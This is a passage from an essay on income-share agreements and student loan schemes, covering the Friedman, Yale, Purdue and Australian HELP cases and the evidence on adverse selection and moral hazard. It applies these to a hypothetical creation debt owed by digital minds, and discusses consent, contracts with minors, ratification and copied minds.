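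The table shows how each scheme, and a graduate tax, would deal with people who repay too little.

| Scheme | When payments stop | Who covers the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman's state scheme | Death or retirement | Higher earners in the scheme |
| Yale's plan | The group clears its debt, the member buys out, or 35 years pass | Other members, then Yale |
| Australia's HELP | The borrower clears the balance | Taxpayers |
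| Repayment Assistance Plan | The borrower clears the balance or qualifies for forgiveness | Taxpayers |
| Graduate tax | The career ends | Higher-earning graduates |

According to Barr's slides, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva criticizes the Australian, New Zealand and British loans for protecting borrowers in bad times without collecting more in good times. She argues that a common pool can stay funded only if it does both. Friedman's scheme and a graduate tax meet her condition, but they charge high earners far more than their training cost. Yale's alumni resented paying extra for their own classmates. A government can keep high earners in the pool by making the tax compulsory, but this removes the choice that made Yale's plan resemble insurance. High earners might still respond by working less.

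High earners can also leave the country. Friedman warned that the most successful graduates would have a reason to emigrate and that enforcing payment abroad could be difficult and expensive. Australia now requires borrowers who move overseas to notify the government and report their income. Atlas Wealth's *HELP Repayments and Overseas Obligations*, a financial adviser's guide, says that better data matching and international data sharing have made these borrowers much easier to track. A loan is probably easier to collect from emigrants than a graduate tax, because the borrower owes a known sum, while the tax is a claim on income that another country is already taxing.

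### A levy on created minds

By inference from the student schemes, a common pool for digital minds would replace the creation debt with a levy. A public fund would pay makers to create minds, and each mind it paid for would owe the fund a share of its earnings above its running costs. The fund would use this money to create later minds or give them starting savings. Makers would be paid upfront and have no claim on the minds afterwards.

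Suppose the fund pays $30,000 each to create 100 minds, and each mind costs $30,000 a year to run. Fifty of them earn just enough to keep running, forty earn $50,000 a year and ten earn $100,000. A 10% levy on earnings above running costs would take nothing from the fifty, $2,000 a year from each of the forty, and $7,000 a year from each of the ten. The total would be $150,000 a year, enough to create five more minds annually. The fund would recover its original $3 million in 20 years, though without interest.

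Yale's experience suggests that the fund, not the other minds, should bear any loss if these forecasts are wrong. It is also a reason not to let the most successful minds buy themselves out cheaply. A buy-out matters more when a private investor holds the claim, because it is the person's way of escaping an owner. A mind that paid a levy to a public fund would have no owner to escape, provided its maker gave up control of its code and hardware.

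A maker that had already been paid would have little reason to care how the mind fared, much like BloomTech once it had sold its contracts. The fund could therefore hold back part of the price until an independent inspector confirmed that the mind was doing well and could support itself. The fund would also need a way to collect from minds that moved, since a mind may be able to transfer to a computer in another country far more easily than a graduate can emigrate. The company hosting the mind could withhold the levy, as employers withhold income tax, but this would work only if the other country cooperated.

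Deciding how many minds to create would be harder. Friedman left the amount of training to the students, who would apply only if they thought it was worth the price. A mind cannot apply for its own creation, so officials would have to decide for it. They would also set the levy. Australian graduates can vote, and their government has raised the repayment threshold and cut their debts. If digital minds had no vote, a government could instead raise their levy to pay for things that benefited only humans. A law could limit the rate and reserve the money for minds, but a later government could change the law unless the minds had some say in it.

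## Whether income shares work as finance

A private funder has to recover its money, and even a public pool needs to know how much it will lose. Economists expect income shares to fail in two ways. Adverse selection happens when people who expect low earnings choose income shares and people who expect high earnings avoid them. Moral hazard happens when people change their work or effort because someone else bears part of the result. Both concerns are decades old. Friedman discussed lost effort in his essay, and in 1975, while Yale's plan was still open, the economist Marc Nerlove published *Some Problems in the Use of Income-contingent Loans for the Finance of Higher Education*. Most of the evidence on how much each problem matters is far more recent.

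### How a pool unravels

The three graduates in the earlier example each received $10,000 in exchange for 4% of their income over ten years. Suppose the one who will earn $100,000 a year had known this in advance. The contract would have cost that graduate about 29% a year, so almost any loan would have been cheaper. If that graduate had borrowed elsewhere, the funder would have advanced $20,000 to the other two and collected $16,000, all from the middle earner.

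To earn 4.7% a year on its $20,000, the funder could charge the middle earner more, about $2,550 a year, or 6.4% of a $40,000 income. It would also have to raise the $20,000 cap on payments, because they would total about $25,500. The middle earner would then be paying for two people's training, at a cost equal to a loan at 22% a year, and anyone who could borrow for less would leave. The graduate on $25,000 would still want the contract, since people earning under the $30,000 floor owe nothing at any percentage.

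| Who still signs | Share needed for a 4.7% return | Yearly cost to the best-paid signer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4% | 29% |
| The middle and low earners | 6.4% | 22% |
| The low earner | No percentage is enough | Nothing |

The funder could drop the income floor and take 5.1% of the low earner's income, which would repay $10,000 with interest. But someone earning $25,000 would then pay as much as they would on a loan, and the reason to prefer an income share was to protect people from that.

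All three might have signed the original contract before any of them knew what they would earn. Each would have had the same chance of owing nothing, and the pool would have paid only 4.7% a year. The pool fails because the graduates know something about their prospects that the funder doesn't. Real students know less than these three, so whether a real market survives depends on how much they know.

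### What students know about their own prospects

*Opportunity Unraveled* (Herbst and Hendren, 2024) estimates this private knowledge from survey data on what college-goers believed about their futures. It compares students who look the same to a funder. If those who expect to earn more usually do, their beliefs contain information that the funder cannot put into its price. Herbst and Hendren found that students had significant private knowledge of their future earnings, and also knew more than a funder could see about whether they would stay in college, find work and repay their loans.

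They estimate that a typical college-goer would have to expect to repay $1.64, with later payments discounted to present value, for every $1 received. The extra 64 cents covers the funder's losses on people with worse prospects who would sign the same contract. On $10,000, that comes to $16,400, compared with about $12,500 for the middle earner in the three-graduate pool. If the share were set so that the typical student expected to repay exactly what they received, and nobody with better prospects signed, the funder would get back only about 61 cents on the dollar.

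Most people dislike risk and would pay extra for protection against low earnings. Herbst and Hendren conclude that students would not pay enough extra to keep the market from unraveling. They reach the same conclusion about loans that borrowers repay only in certain circumstances. They think moral hazard, mistaken beliefs and other sources of credit are each less likely explanations for why these markets are missing.

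Friedman instead attributed the scarcity of income shares mainly to the cost of tracking people. He wanted terms to vary with predicted earnings, which deals with differences the funder can see, but his essay does not discuss what happens when students can predict their earnings better than the funder can. Tracking has become much easier since 1955, yet income shares remain a small market, which fits Herbst and Hendren's account better than his.

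Herbst and Hendren estimate that subsidies would bring significant gains by opening the missing markets and insuring students against part of the risk of going to college. Subsidizing income shares is closer to Friedman's position than his opposition to plain subsidies suggests. A subsidized income share still collects more from graduates who do well, so the public would cover only the gap that adverse selection leaves. Friedman's worry that politicians would expand the subsidy beyond that gap still applies.

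The economist Joseph Stiglitz emphasizes a different remedy, preventing people from leaving. He argues that adverse selection can be serious enough to limit income-contingent loans to areas where forced pooling is plausible, such as higher education. Forced pooling would make the arrangement work for the three graduates without a subsidy, since the original 4% earns its 4.7% as long as the high earner stays. Yale's pool lacked this protection because members could leave.

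The $1.64 figure applies to a contract open to typical college-goers. A funder might still be viable if it serves a narrow group, accepts a low return or has customers with poor alternatives. Purdue University's program met most or all of these conditions.

### Purdue's Back a Boiler program

Purdue, a public university in Indiana, began offering ISAs for the 2016–17 academic year through a program called Back a Boiler. In the program's first year, the Purdue Research Foundation paid just over $2 million to about 160 juniors and seniors in 79 majors. Students could apply only if they still needed money after using up scholarships, grants and the cheaper federal loans. For most, the alternative was a Parent PLUS loan, a federal loan that the student's parent takes out and must repay.

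*Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement* (Mumford 2020) describes an agreement in which students gave up 2.5% to 5.4% of their income for 80 to 116 months for each $10,000 they received. The percentage depended only on a student's major and year, and seniors got the best terms because they would start paying sooner and were less likely to switch to a lower-paying major. Grades did not affect the percentage, although Palacios had expected funders to use them. Payments stopped once they totaled 2.5 times the sum advanced, and students paid nothing in any year when they earned less than $20,000.

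A mathematics major who received $10,000 through an ISA, for instance, owed 3% of income for eight years. Mathematics graduates who went straight into work started on about $66,300, so the first year's payment would be about $1,990. A Parent PLUS loan for the same amount, at 7.1% interest with a 4.2% fee, cost $1,595 a year for ten years. If the graduate's pay never rose, the ISA and the loan would each cost just under $16,000 in total. If pay rose by 4% a year, the ISA would cost about $18,300.

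Mumford, an economist at Purdue, wanted to know whether the students who signed income share agreements were the ones with the worst prospects. Researchers usually can't answer this because they don't know who considered a contract and turned it down. In the first two years of Purdue's program, students had to apply to learn their percentage or term. Mumford therefore assumed that the applicants included everyone seriously interested, and compared those who accepted with those who saw their terms and declined. Students accepted 442 of the program's 860 offers, taking about $13,000 each.

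The two groups were alike in nearly every way Mumford could measure. Students who accepted had similar test scores and came from majors with similar starting salaries, and their earlier grades were slightly higher, the opposite of what adverse selection predicts. He also surveyed the applicants and found no link between signing and their attitudes to debt and risk, their patience or their optimism. Only how involved parents were in the student's financial decisions seemed to matter. This makes sense when the alternative is a loan in the parent's name, because a family choosing between the parent's debt and the student's may not be thinking mainly about what the student will earn.

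How a funder describes the contract also affects who signs. In a survey experiment (Webber, Aksu and Hartley 2023), nearly 3,000 students at a large nonprofit university chose between a federal loan and a hypothetical ISA. Students were 43% more likely to choose the ISA when the description stressed that it insured them against low income and had a shorter maximum term than when the description was neutral. If wording can change people's choices this much, many are not choosing based on a precise forecast of their own pay, and a pool of such people should unravel more slowly.

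The same evidence gives less reason to think students got a good deal. Mumford estimated that more than 90% of applicants would have paid less in total with a Parent PLUS loan. He argues that protection against low earnings justifies the extra cost for students who dislike risk. He may be right, but students can overpay for insurance. Purdue also put "this is not a loan" prominently at the top of its offer page, much as Better Future Forward did on its application forms.

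Mumford's results contain one sign of trouble for the funder. In the 2020 draft, the starting salaries of students who signed were $3,000 to $5,000 lower than those of similar students who declined. Mumford's later version puts the average gap at $5,000 and finds that signing raised the chance of graduating by 3 percentage points. A $5,000 gap would cut a typical mathematics graduate's payments by about 7.5%. Better graduation rates would recover some of this, since graduates usually earn more. The salary gap may come from moral hazard, if the ISA made graduates less concerned about pay, or from adverse selection, if those who signed already expected lower pay for reasons Mumford couldn't measure.

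Purdue's program had over 25% more contracts for fall 2019 than a year earlier, according to the Purdue Research Foundation's *Record number of Purdue students participate in income share agreement program* (2019). Purdue stopped offering new contracts in 2022, the year the Education Department told colleges that ISAs could be private education loans. The timing suggests that regulation played a part, but it doesn't prove it.

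The closure is weak evidence about whether the contracts made money. The first seniors to sign graduated in 2017 and had six months before payments began, so even the shortest term would have run into 2024. *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program* (Pollack, 2025) reports new research suggesting that the program gave students an affordable and nondiscriminatory alternative to Parent PLUS loans, and calls for more study. Investors would still need to know the return on the whole pool after the last payment.

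### Five dollars of extra work

Friedman explains moral hazard with an example in a footnote. Someone is just willing to do some extra work for $5. If they owe a 10% income share, they would keep only $4.50, so they turn the work down.

Suppose this person would do the job for anything above $4.80. Without the income share, they would come out 20 cents ahead. With it, they would come out 30 cents behind, so they turn the job down and the funder loses the 50 cents it would have collected. The funder would have done better to accept 10 cents, but it can't tell which jobs are this close to not being worthwhile. Income tax has the same effect, and the two add up. If tax already takes $1.50 of the $5, a 10% share of the full amount cuts what the person keeps from $3.50 to $3.

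Friedman thought a fixed loan might cause less of this, because the borrower owes the same however much they earn. But he pointed out that fixed loans create a distortion too, because people who choose pleasant, poorly paid work default more often and the lender in effect subsidizes that work.

Repayment terms can affect students' job choices in other ways too. Fu, Li and Zafar, in *Moral Hazard and the Sustainability of Income-Driven Repayment Plans*, asked the same students to choose between job profiles under several repayment plans. Under the standard plan, 36% invested less in their own human capital than they otherwise would have. A graduate with a large fixed monthly payment might take a job that pays well now instead of one that teaches them more. Fu and colleagues call income-driven repayment a "double-edged sword". A fair test of an income share has to compare it with the loan it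 replaces, because the loan also affects what people do.

Moral hazard can begin before the student has a job. SIEPR's *Payback time* points out that under income-driven repayment, a student's monthly payment depends on their income, not on how much they borrowed. Students may therefore borrow more than they would otherwise. Purdue's ISA avoided this because a student who took twice as much money gave up twice the share of income.

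### Earnings near the repayment threshold

Economists can use income-contingent loans to measure how much repayment reduces borrowers' effort. If borrowers hold their earnings down to avoid repaying, tax records should show unusually many people just below the repayment threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern called bunching.

Australia's old rule charged borrowers a percentage of their whole income once it crossed a threshold, which gave them an unusually strong reason to keep their income just below it. At the threshold Chapman and Leigh studied in *Do very high tax rates induce bunching?*, earning one more dollar meant repaying about A$760, an effective tax rate of 76,000% on that dollar. In a sample of tax returns, they found bunching below the threshold that was statistically significant but economically small. They estimated that it cost the government less than A$1 million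 a year, a small fraction of total repayments, and that the economic loss from people changing their behavior was also under A$1 million.

England and New Zealand charge student loan repayments only on earnings above a threshold, at rates of 9% and 12% respectively, according to Norton's *Why does the Universities Accord final report suggest repaying HELP debt* (2024).

Britton and Gruber (2019) studied this gentler kind of rule in *Do Income Contingent Student Loan Programs Distort Earnings?* They linked the records of people who took out student loans in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2008 to their tax records from 2001–02 to 2013–14. They looked for bunching in earnings and used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes change over time for groups that a rule affects differently. They found strong evidence against the idea that the repayment plan changed how much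 people worked.

The most recent of these studies, de Silva's *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* (2025), finds a clearer response. It uses a change in Australia's repayment schedule to isolate the effect of the repayment rules. People might earn a particular amount for many reasons, but only those rules give them a reason to change their earnings when the threshold moves. Borrowers reduced their labor supply to lower their repayments, and the response was larger among those who could easily vary their hours, were less likely to repay in full, or were short of cash.

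de Silva then used these responses to estimate a model of how people choose their work over time. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, he calculates that replacing fixed payments with income-based ones would raise households' average lifetime consumption by nearly 1.5%, even though borrowers would repay the same amount on average. Forgiving every student loan would raise it by less than twice as much, at a very large cost to taxpayers. His estimates therefore support both sides of the usual argument, since people do work less to avoid repayment, but the protection is worth more than the work it costs.

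Matsuda and Mazur (2020), in *College Education and Income Contingent Loans in Equilibrium*, reach a similar conclusion using a model that matches the United States economy and also lets students study less hard and drop out. They describe the social cost of moral hazard as mild, but this result depends on the model's assumptions in a way that evidence from the tax records doesn't.

### From loans to income shares

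These results come from loans with a balance, which affects how they apply to ISAs. Suppose an Australian borrower earns an extra A$1,000 and has to repay 15% of it. If they will eventually clear their debt, the A$150 payment reduces what they owe later, so they lose little by earning more. A borrower who will never clear the debt loses the A$150 for good. This may be why the borrowers least likely to repay responded most in de Silva's study.

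An ISA has no balance to pay down. If the middle earner of the three graduates makes an extra $1,000, they pay another $40 and owe no less afterward. The high earner will reach the $20,000 cap anyway, so extra income just gets them there a little sooner. An ISA therefore discourages extra work most among people who earn enough to pay but not enough to reach the cap. The loan studies probably understate the effect on these people for each percentage point charged. But a 4% share is less than half the rate that graduates in England pay on income above the threshold.

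A jump in payments at the income floor can make the effect much worse. Under BloomTech's 17% share, a graduate had to earn more than $60,000 to keep as much as someone earning just under the $50,000 floor.

Purdue designed its rules to distinguish bad luck from choice. Participants who left the workforce to study or care for family paid nothing during that time, but Mumford explains that Purdue then extended their contracts by up to 60 months, which postponed the payments. Participants who were looking for work, or who worked full-time for less than $20,000, also paid nothing, but those months still counted toward the contract's term, so the payments were canceled.

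The British and Australian studies also help explain the lower salaries at Purdue. A student who received the average $13,000 owed roughly 3% to 7% of income, so earning $5,000 less reduced their payments by between about $160 and $350 a year. Graduates in the UK, most of whom paid 9% above the threshold, did not noticeably change how much they worked, so Purdue graduates are unlikely to have given up $5,000 to save a few hundred. Some of them may have felt secure enough to choose a more enjoyable job, but others had probably planned on lower-paid work before they signed, which would be adverse selection that Mumford's comparison missed.

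If so, his findings are compatible with Herbst and Hendren's. A funder can observe test scores and grades and charge for them, and Herbst and Hendren measured what students know beyond such information. The loss at Purdue was much smaller than the 39 cents on the dollar they estimated, perhaps because Purdue's students had few cheap alternatives.

The studies suggest that adverse selection is a bigger threat to private funders than moral hazard, which seems small enough for a well-designed contract to handle. There is still little evidence from ISAs themselves, though the field experiment with Chancen's graduates should add to it.

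Collecting the money is a separate problem. Stiglitz points out that people have more reason to underreport their income when they have to hand over more of it in total. He thinks the United States could greatly expand income-contingent loans because so many payments are electronic and top tax rates are low. Purdue could get participants' earnings records directly from the tax authorities, whereas Yale had depended on participants to report their income honestly.

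### When the maker knows more than the mind

Nobody has tested any of this on digital minds, so the rest of the argument is inference from the human evidence. With a creation debt, the funder would probably have better information than the mind. A maker would know how it had built the mind, and might have run an identical copy in the same job for months.

The mind also could not look for a cheaper loan before it existed. This is a version of the forced pooling that Stiglitz recommends, and it would stop the best earners from refusing the contract as the high earner did. They might still leave later if the contract included a cheap buy-out.

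A funder with perfect information would have no reason to pool people. If it had known what the three graduates would earn, it could have charged the middle earner 3.2% and the high earner 1.3%, recovered each $10,000 with 4.7% interest, and turned the low earner away. No graduate would subsidize another, so a fixed loan could do everything the income share did. A maker that could predict earnings this well would not create a mind it expected to earn too little to repay its funding, unless it had another reason to.

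Good information about future earnings could also hurt the minds that do get created. Without competitors, a funder can charge people more than their own cost. A maker that knows a mind will earn $50,000, and is the only possible funder, could set the share by what the mind can afford instead of what it cost to create. A law limiting payments to the cost of creation plus a fixed return would prevent this, but someone independent would have to check what the maker claimed to have spent.

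Even a careful test of a copy shows only how well the mind can do the work today, not whether customers will want that work in five years. A share of earnings handles this risk better than a fixed debt does. But pooling many contracts may not protect the funder from it if copies of the same mind lose their customers at the same time.

Adverse selection would reappear if the maker sold its claims to investors. Suppose a maker has created two minds that each owe it 40% of their earnings above running costs for five years. The maker knows from tests on copies that one will earn $20,000 a year above running costs and the other $5,000, so the claims will bring in $40,000 and $10,000. An investor who can't tell them apart offers the average, $25,000 each. The maker sells the weaker claim and keeps the stronger one, and the investor loses $15,000. Once investors learn this, they offer only $10,000,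 and the maker can no longer get a fair price for claims on its best minds.

The maker could prevent this by selling an equal part of every claim and keeping the rest, or by letting investors see the test results and rerun the test to check them. Either would be easier for a maker than for a student, who cannot prove what they privately expect to earn.

### What a digital mind gives up by working

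The worker in Friedman's example turned down the $5 because the income share made no allowance for their effort. Nobody can measure a person's tiredness and deduct it. But part of the burden of work for a digital mind would be a bill for computing power, which the contract could deduct.

If a job pays $5 and uses $4.50 of computing power, the mind gains 50 cents before paying investors. A contract that takes 16% of all earnings would take 80 cents, so the mind would lose 30 cents by taking the job. A contract that takes 40% of earnings above running costs would take 20 cents and leave the mind with 30 cents. Despite its higher percentage, the second contract never makes a profitable job unprofitable.

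This works only if computing power is all the mind gives up to do the work. It might also dislike the job or have other things to do. Suppose the job uses $3 of computing power and the mind wouldn't do it for less than $1.50 on top of that. The job would still produce a net gain of 50 cents, but both contracts leave the mind only $1.20, so it refuses. Moral hazard then works just as it does for a person.

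The response might be even stronger in new digital minds. In Australia, de Silva found the largest responses among people who had flexible hours, little cash and a low chance of repaying in full. All three could apply to a new digital mind, which might be able to take on work by the minute, would start with no savings, and could owe so much that it never expected to repay in full.

A digital mind could also avoid payment in ways that a graduate cannot. If its contract lasted ten calendar years and storage was cheap, it could pause itself for ten years and wake up owing nothing. The contract could instead count only the time when the mind is running, much as Purdue extended contracts for people who left the workforce. But Purdue limited its extensions to 60 months, and a mind that could pause indefinitely might wait out any such limit.

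A digital mind's payment records could be better than a person's, because it would probably receive its wages electronically. But a customer could pay it in computing time instead of money. If the contract counted only money, the mind would have a reason to prefer this, much as Friedman's doctors had a reason to prefer pleasant research to well-paid private practice. The contract would have to assign a money value to such payments.

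Unlike a student lender, the maker could also build a mind that enjoys the work, or that doesn't care how much of the money it keeps. Such a mind would take the $5 job under either contract, so the funder would face no moral hazard. But the maker would have removed the mind's main reason to object to a bad contract, which makes its agreement much harder to trust.

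## Whether a mind can be bound by a contract made before it existed

An adult student who is offered an ISA can read the terms, compare them with a loan and say no. Even the baseball players who later sued over the income shares they had sold signed as adults, and they would have given up only the money by refusing. A digital mind has no chance to review or refuse a creation debt, so a maker that wants to collect needs a substitute for the mind's agreement.

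### Contracts with children

American law usually lets a minor make a contract and then cancel it, either before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. The adult on the other side has no such right. In many states a minor who cancels has to return only what they still have, so a 17-year-old who buys a car on credit and wrecks it may owe just the wrecked car.

A rule like the one that lets minors cancel contracts would let a digital mind cancel its creation debt for some time after it came into existence. A minor who cancels the purchase of a car can return the car, but a mind has nothing to return except itself. The rule would have to state that a mind can cancel the debt and keep running, because the right to cancel would not protect a mind that could be switched off for using it.

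The law holds minors to some debts, and a maker might try to use these exceptions. A minor with no parent able to provide for them must pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food, shelter and medical care. Federal law also stops borrowers from escaping a federal student loan on the ground that they were under 18 when they signed. The student loan exception doesn't help the maker much, because a 17-year-old borrower chose to sign, which a mind that didn't yet exist could not do. The exception for necessities fits running costs quite well, so a new mind that buys computing power could fairly owe the market price for it. But that exception doesn't cover the cost of creating the mind, because creation met no need that the mind already had.

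The maker could also argue that these rules protect the immature, and that a digital mind might reason like an adult from its first moment. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes minds that could be "psychologically mature, chronologically young". That maturity is a good reason to hold a mind to contracts it signs after its creation, but a poor reason to bind it beforehand, because if it can understand the terms at once, the maker could have waited and asked for its consent.

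California's law on child performers deals with a similar conflict over money. Jackie Coogan, who became famous alongside Charlie Chaplin in *The Kid* (1921), earned millions as a child. His mother and stepfather spent most of it, and when he sued them in 1938 he recovered only about $126,000, because the law gave a child's wages to the parents. California passed the Coogan law the next year and strengthened it around 2000. A child's pay under an entertainment contract now belongs to the child, and 15% of the gross goes into a trust that nobody can spend until the child grows up. If a studio gets a court to approve the contract, the child can no longer cancel it.

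Coogan's parents had paid for his upbringing, but today's law doesn't let parents treat a child performer's wages as repayment. A creation debt, by contrast, would give the maker an early claim on the mind's pay. If California's rule applied to a mind earning $50,000 a year, $7,500 of its first year's pay would go into savings, enough to cover three months of running costs at $30,000 a year.

### The price of an upbringing

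If grown children owed their parents for the cost of an upbringing they never asked for, the maker of a digital mind could claim a similar debt from it. The philosopher Jane English argued in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that grown children owe their parents nothing. Someone who asks a neighbor to take in their mail owes a favor in return, but an unrequested sacrifice creates no debt. English thought grown children should often help their parents, but as friends help each other, not as repayment.

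*Prague Restaurants and the Duties of Adult Children* (2014), a blog post, introduces English's argument with a restaurant's "table charge", which the writer guesses is for standard items like bread and water that nobody ordered. A diner can dispute the bill and eat elsewhere next time, but a mind whose maker also runs its computers is in a much weaker position.

*Duties to Aging Parents* makes a separate objection, that parents have a duty to provide substantial care and nobody owes repayment to a person who was only doing their duty. This goes further than English's argument, which would allow a maker to charge a mind for extra training it had asked for. If the maker had a duty to give the mind enough computing power to get started, it could not bill the mind for that power even if the mind had asked for it.

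The law sometimes makes people pay for help they never requested. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that doctors who operated on an unconscious man after a streetcar accident could claim a reasonable fee from his estate, even though he died without waking. Creating a mind is different, even though its maker also gives something valuable to someone who could not ask for it, because the doctors' patient was already in danger and nobody is in danger of not being created. The court also held that the man's wealth should not affect the fee. On that reasoning, a mind would owe at most a fixed sum, not a share of its earnings.

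Roughly half the states also have laws that can make adults support parents in need. Pennsylvania's law applies only if the parent is poor and the child can afford to help, and it excuses a child whom the parent abandoned for ten years. A wealthy parent gets nothing, no matter how much the upbringing cost. These laws work more like a safety net for parents than a repayment plan, so they would be of little use to a company seeking a return on the minds it made.

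The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that creators may owe something to those they create, rather than the other way around. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops gold cubes, each worth $5 million, from a plane onto people he cannot consult. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad to have the gold, but Shiffrin thinks the donor still owes him for the arm. In her view, breaking someone's arm without consent can be acceptable to save them from something worse, but not to give them a bonus.

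Shiffrin thinks parents do something similar. They give their children a life that is usually good but comes with pain, hard choices and death, and the children could not agree to any of this. Creating them also did not rescue them from anything, since they were not suffering before. Shiffrin concludes that parents may owe their children compensation even for a good life, though she does not think having children is always wrong. If she is right, a creation debt would charge a new mind for a benefit that came with harms it could not agree to, when its creators may owe it compensation.

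Shiffrin's argument may prove too much, since most people would find it strange to claim damages from their parents for an ordinary life. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2001) argues, by contrast, that parents' only special duty to their offspring is to ensure that their lives are likely to be worth living, though it concedes that some of its claims conflict with common sense. A maker could meet that duty and still leave a mind with very little. But a mind would not owe its maker anything just because the maker owed it almost nothing.

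Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, take a position closer to ordinary views of parenthood. They argue that if an AI resembled humans in every morally relevant way, having created it would not reduce humans' duties to it and would probably add to them.

A debt is also easier to remedy than most of the burdens that come with being born. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan discusses children whose lives are not worth living, and points out that their parents could often have avoided this only by conceiving at another time, which would have produced a different child. The maker of a digital mind can run exactly the same mind with or without a debt, and can cancel the debt at any time, which would benefit the mind that already exists.

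### Approval after the fact

A minor who reaches adulthood can ratify an earlier contract, either by saying so or by carrying on with it, and then loses the right to cancel. A mind might ratify its creation debt in the same way. Company law offers a closer precedent, because a company can take on contracts made before it existed. In the United States, if founders sign a lease before their company legally exists, the company owes nothing under it unless it adopts the lease, and the founders usually remain liable.

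Founders who control a new company could make it approve anything, and the House of Lords dealt with that problem in *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878). A syndicate paid £55,000 for the lease of a Caribbean island with phosphate deposits, then set up a company and sold it the lease for £110,000. The syndicate had chosen the directors who accepted the price. The court let the company undo the purchase because the syndicate had not given it an independent board that knew the facts. A mind's maker would have more influence over it than the syndicate had over its directors, because the maker could choose what the mind wanted.

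Bostrom and Shulman hold that AIs able to judge their own creation should be "designed and treated" so that they are likely to approve of it. A maker could achieve this by treating a mind well or by designing one that is easily satisfied. Bostrom and Shulman do not think giving AIs particular motivations is wrong in general, but they would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its creation. A mind that approves of being created may still object to the debt, just as people who are glad to be alive can object to something their parents did, so a maker would have to ask about the debt separately.

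Copying makes approval even less informative. Suppose a maker builds 100 versions of a mind and offers each one a contract that takes 60% of its earnings above running costs. Only five accept. The maker then makes 2,000 copies of each of the five and stops running the others, so it now has 10,000 minds that all agree to the contract. If only five human students in a hundred accepted a funder's terms, the funder would have to improve its offer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant AI could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" if there were a market for compliance. Partly for this reason, they do not think informed consent reliably protects AIs, even those as capable as a human adult.

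*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses engineered consent at more length, but for new minds built to support the rights and privileges of existing humans. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people would object to shaping a child's attitudes by genetic engineering, partly because this bypasses the child's own mind and will. They see two differences with digital minds. Parents can leave the natural default of human reproduction alone, but a programmer has to give a mind some preferences and might reasonably choose ones with good results. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could perhaps be free of such conflict. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to have settled the question.

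Neither difference does much to justify a creation debt. Parents have to choose some school for their child, but that does not entitle them to pick one that trains the child to hand over its wages. A mind that felt no inner conflict about its debt would be spared some distress, but it would also be less likely to complain about unfair terms. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* describes a related temptation to build human-grade AI that already wants to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. The chapter argues that such minds need the freedom to explore values other than the ones people might give them.

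The precedents suggest that a mind's approval of a creation debt would be genuine only if someone other than the maker explained the terms and the maker had not trained the mind to give a particular answer. The mind would also need to run for a while with its costs covered and no payments due, and then be free to refuse the debt and keep running.

A right to refuse the debt would be expensive for makers. Suppose a maker spends $30,000 on each of 100 minds and 40 of them refuse the debt. The other 60 would have to repay $50,000 each for the maker to break even. At that price more would refuse, and the pool could unravel as it does with students. The maker would probably create fewer minds, or only those whose cost it could recover in some other way. That loss counts against a right of refusal, especially for anyone who thinks creating good lives is valuable, but it does not mean that the minds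 who refuse the debt have consented to it.

### When a copy remembers agreeing

A mind copied from another is a harder case. Hanson's uploaded lawyer, for example, could read the terms, agree that her copy will repay the cost of its hardware, and then be copied. The copy would remember reading the terms and agreeing to them.

There is a good argument for holding the copy to the contract. A 40-year-old has to repay a loan they signed at 20, even if their personality and opinions have changed since. A new copy is much more like the original than that 40-year-old is like their younger self. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related AI instances may share some rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible later in life for what they did earlier. The copy would also know why it had agreed and whether anyone had pressured it, while no child knows its parents' reasons that well.

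The argument against holding the copy to the contract is that the copy may be a new person who remembers a promise someone else made. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The comparison with the 40-year-old is also imperfect because the person who borrows at 20 both gets the money and has to repay it. The lawyer goes home to her spouse and savings and owes nothing, while the copy starts life in debt. If the lawyer also receives a fee for allowing the copy, her interests conflict with the copy's, much as Coogan's mother's interests conflicted with his.

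The original's agreement is still better than anything a maker could offer for a wholly new mind, because she knows what the copy wants and has some reason to care what happens to it. Her agreement would be more convincing if she might owe the debt herself. For example, she could agree to let a coin toss after the copying decide which of the two owed it, which would give her reason to refuse any terms she was unwilling to live under.

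Her agreement would also cover only what she had in mind when she gave it. Consenting to one copy tomorrow is different from consenting to a thousand copies over the next ten years, which might compete with one another and lower their own wages. If the maker edited the copy to care less about its pay, her agreement would no longer be a good guide to what the copy would accept. The copy's memory of agreeing cannot settle a dispute, since a maker that controls the file might be able to add that memory. An independent party would need to keep a record of what the original was told and what she said.

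A simple safeguard would be to ask the copy again soon after it wakes. If the original's agreement was a good guide, nearly every copy would say yes, and the funder would lose little by asking. If many copies refused, the original probably had not understood what she was agreeing to on their behalf. The safeguard would not solve the problem of compliance, because a funder would still prefer to copy people who agree to almost anything. The argument also does not apply to a mind built from scratch, which has no original whose consent it could inherit.

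### Born owing taxes

The best reply on the maker's behalf is that people are already born into obligations they never accepted. The United States government owes more than $38 trillion, or over $110,000 for each resident, including newborns. Those children will pay taxes to service debts incurred before they were born, and to keep roads and courts running. If this is acceptable, a creation debt cannot be wrong merely because the mind never agreed to it.

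Some obligations, such as taxes, do not depend on consent, but taxes have features that help to justify them. One is the right to vote, which graduates don't get from a private funder who takes a share of their pay. Not every taxpayer can vote, but child workers will be able to later, and most foreign residents chose to come. A mind that owed a debt for its own creation could change the terms only if its maker agreed.

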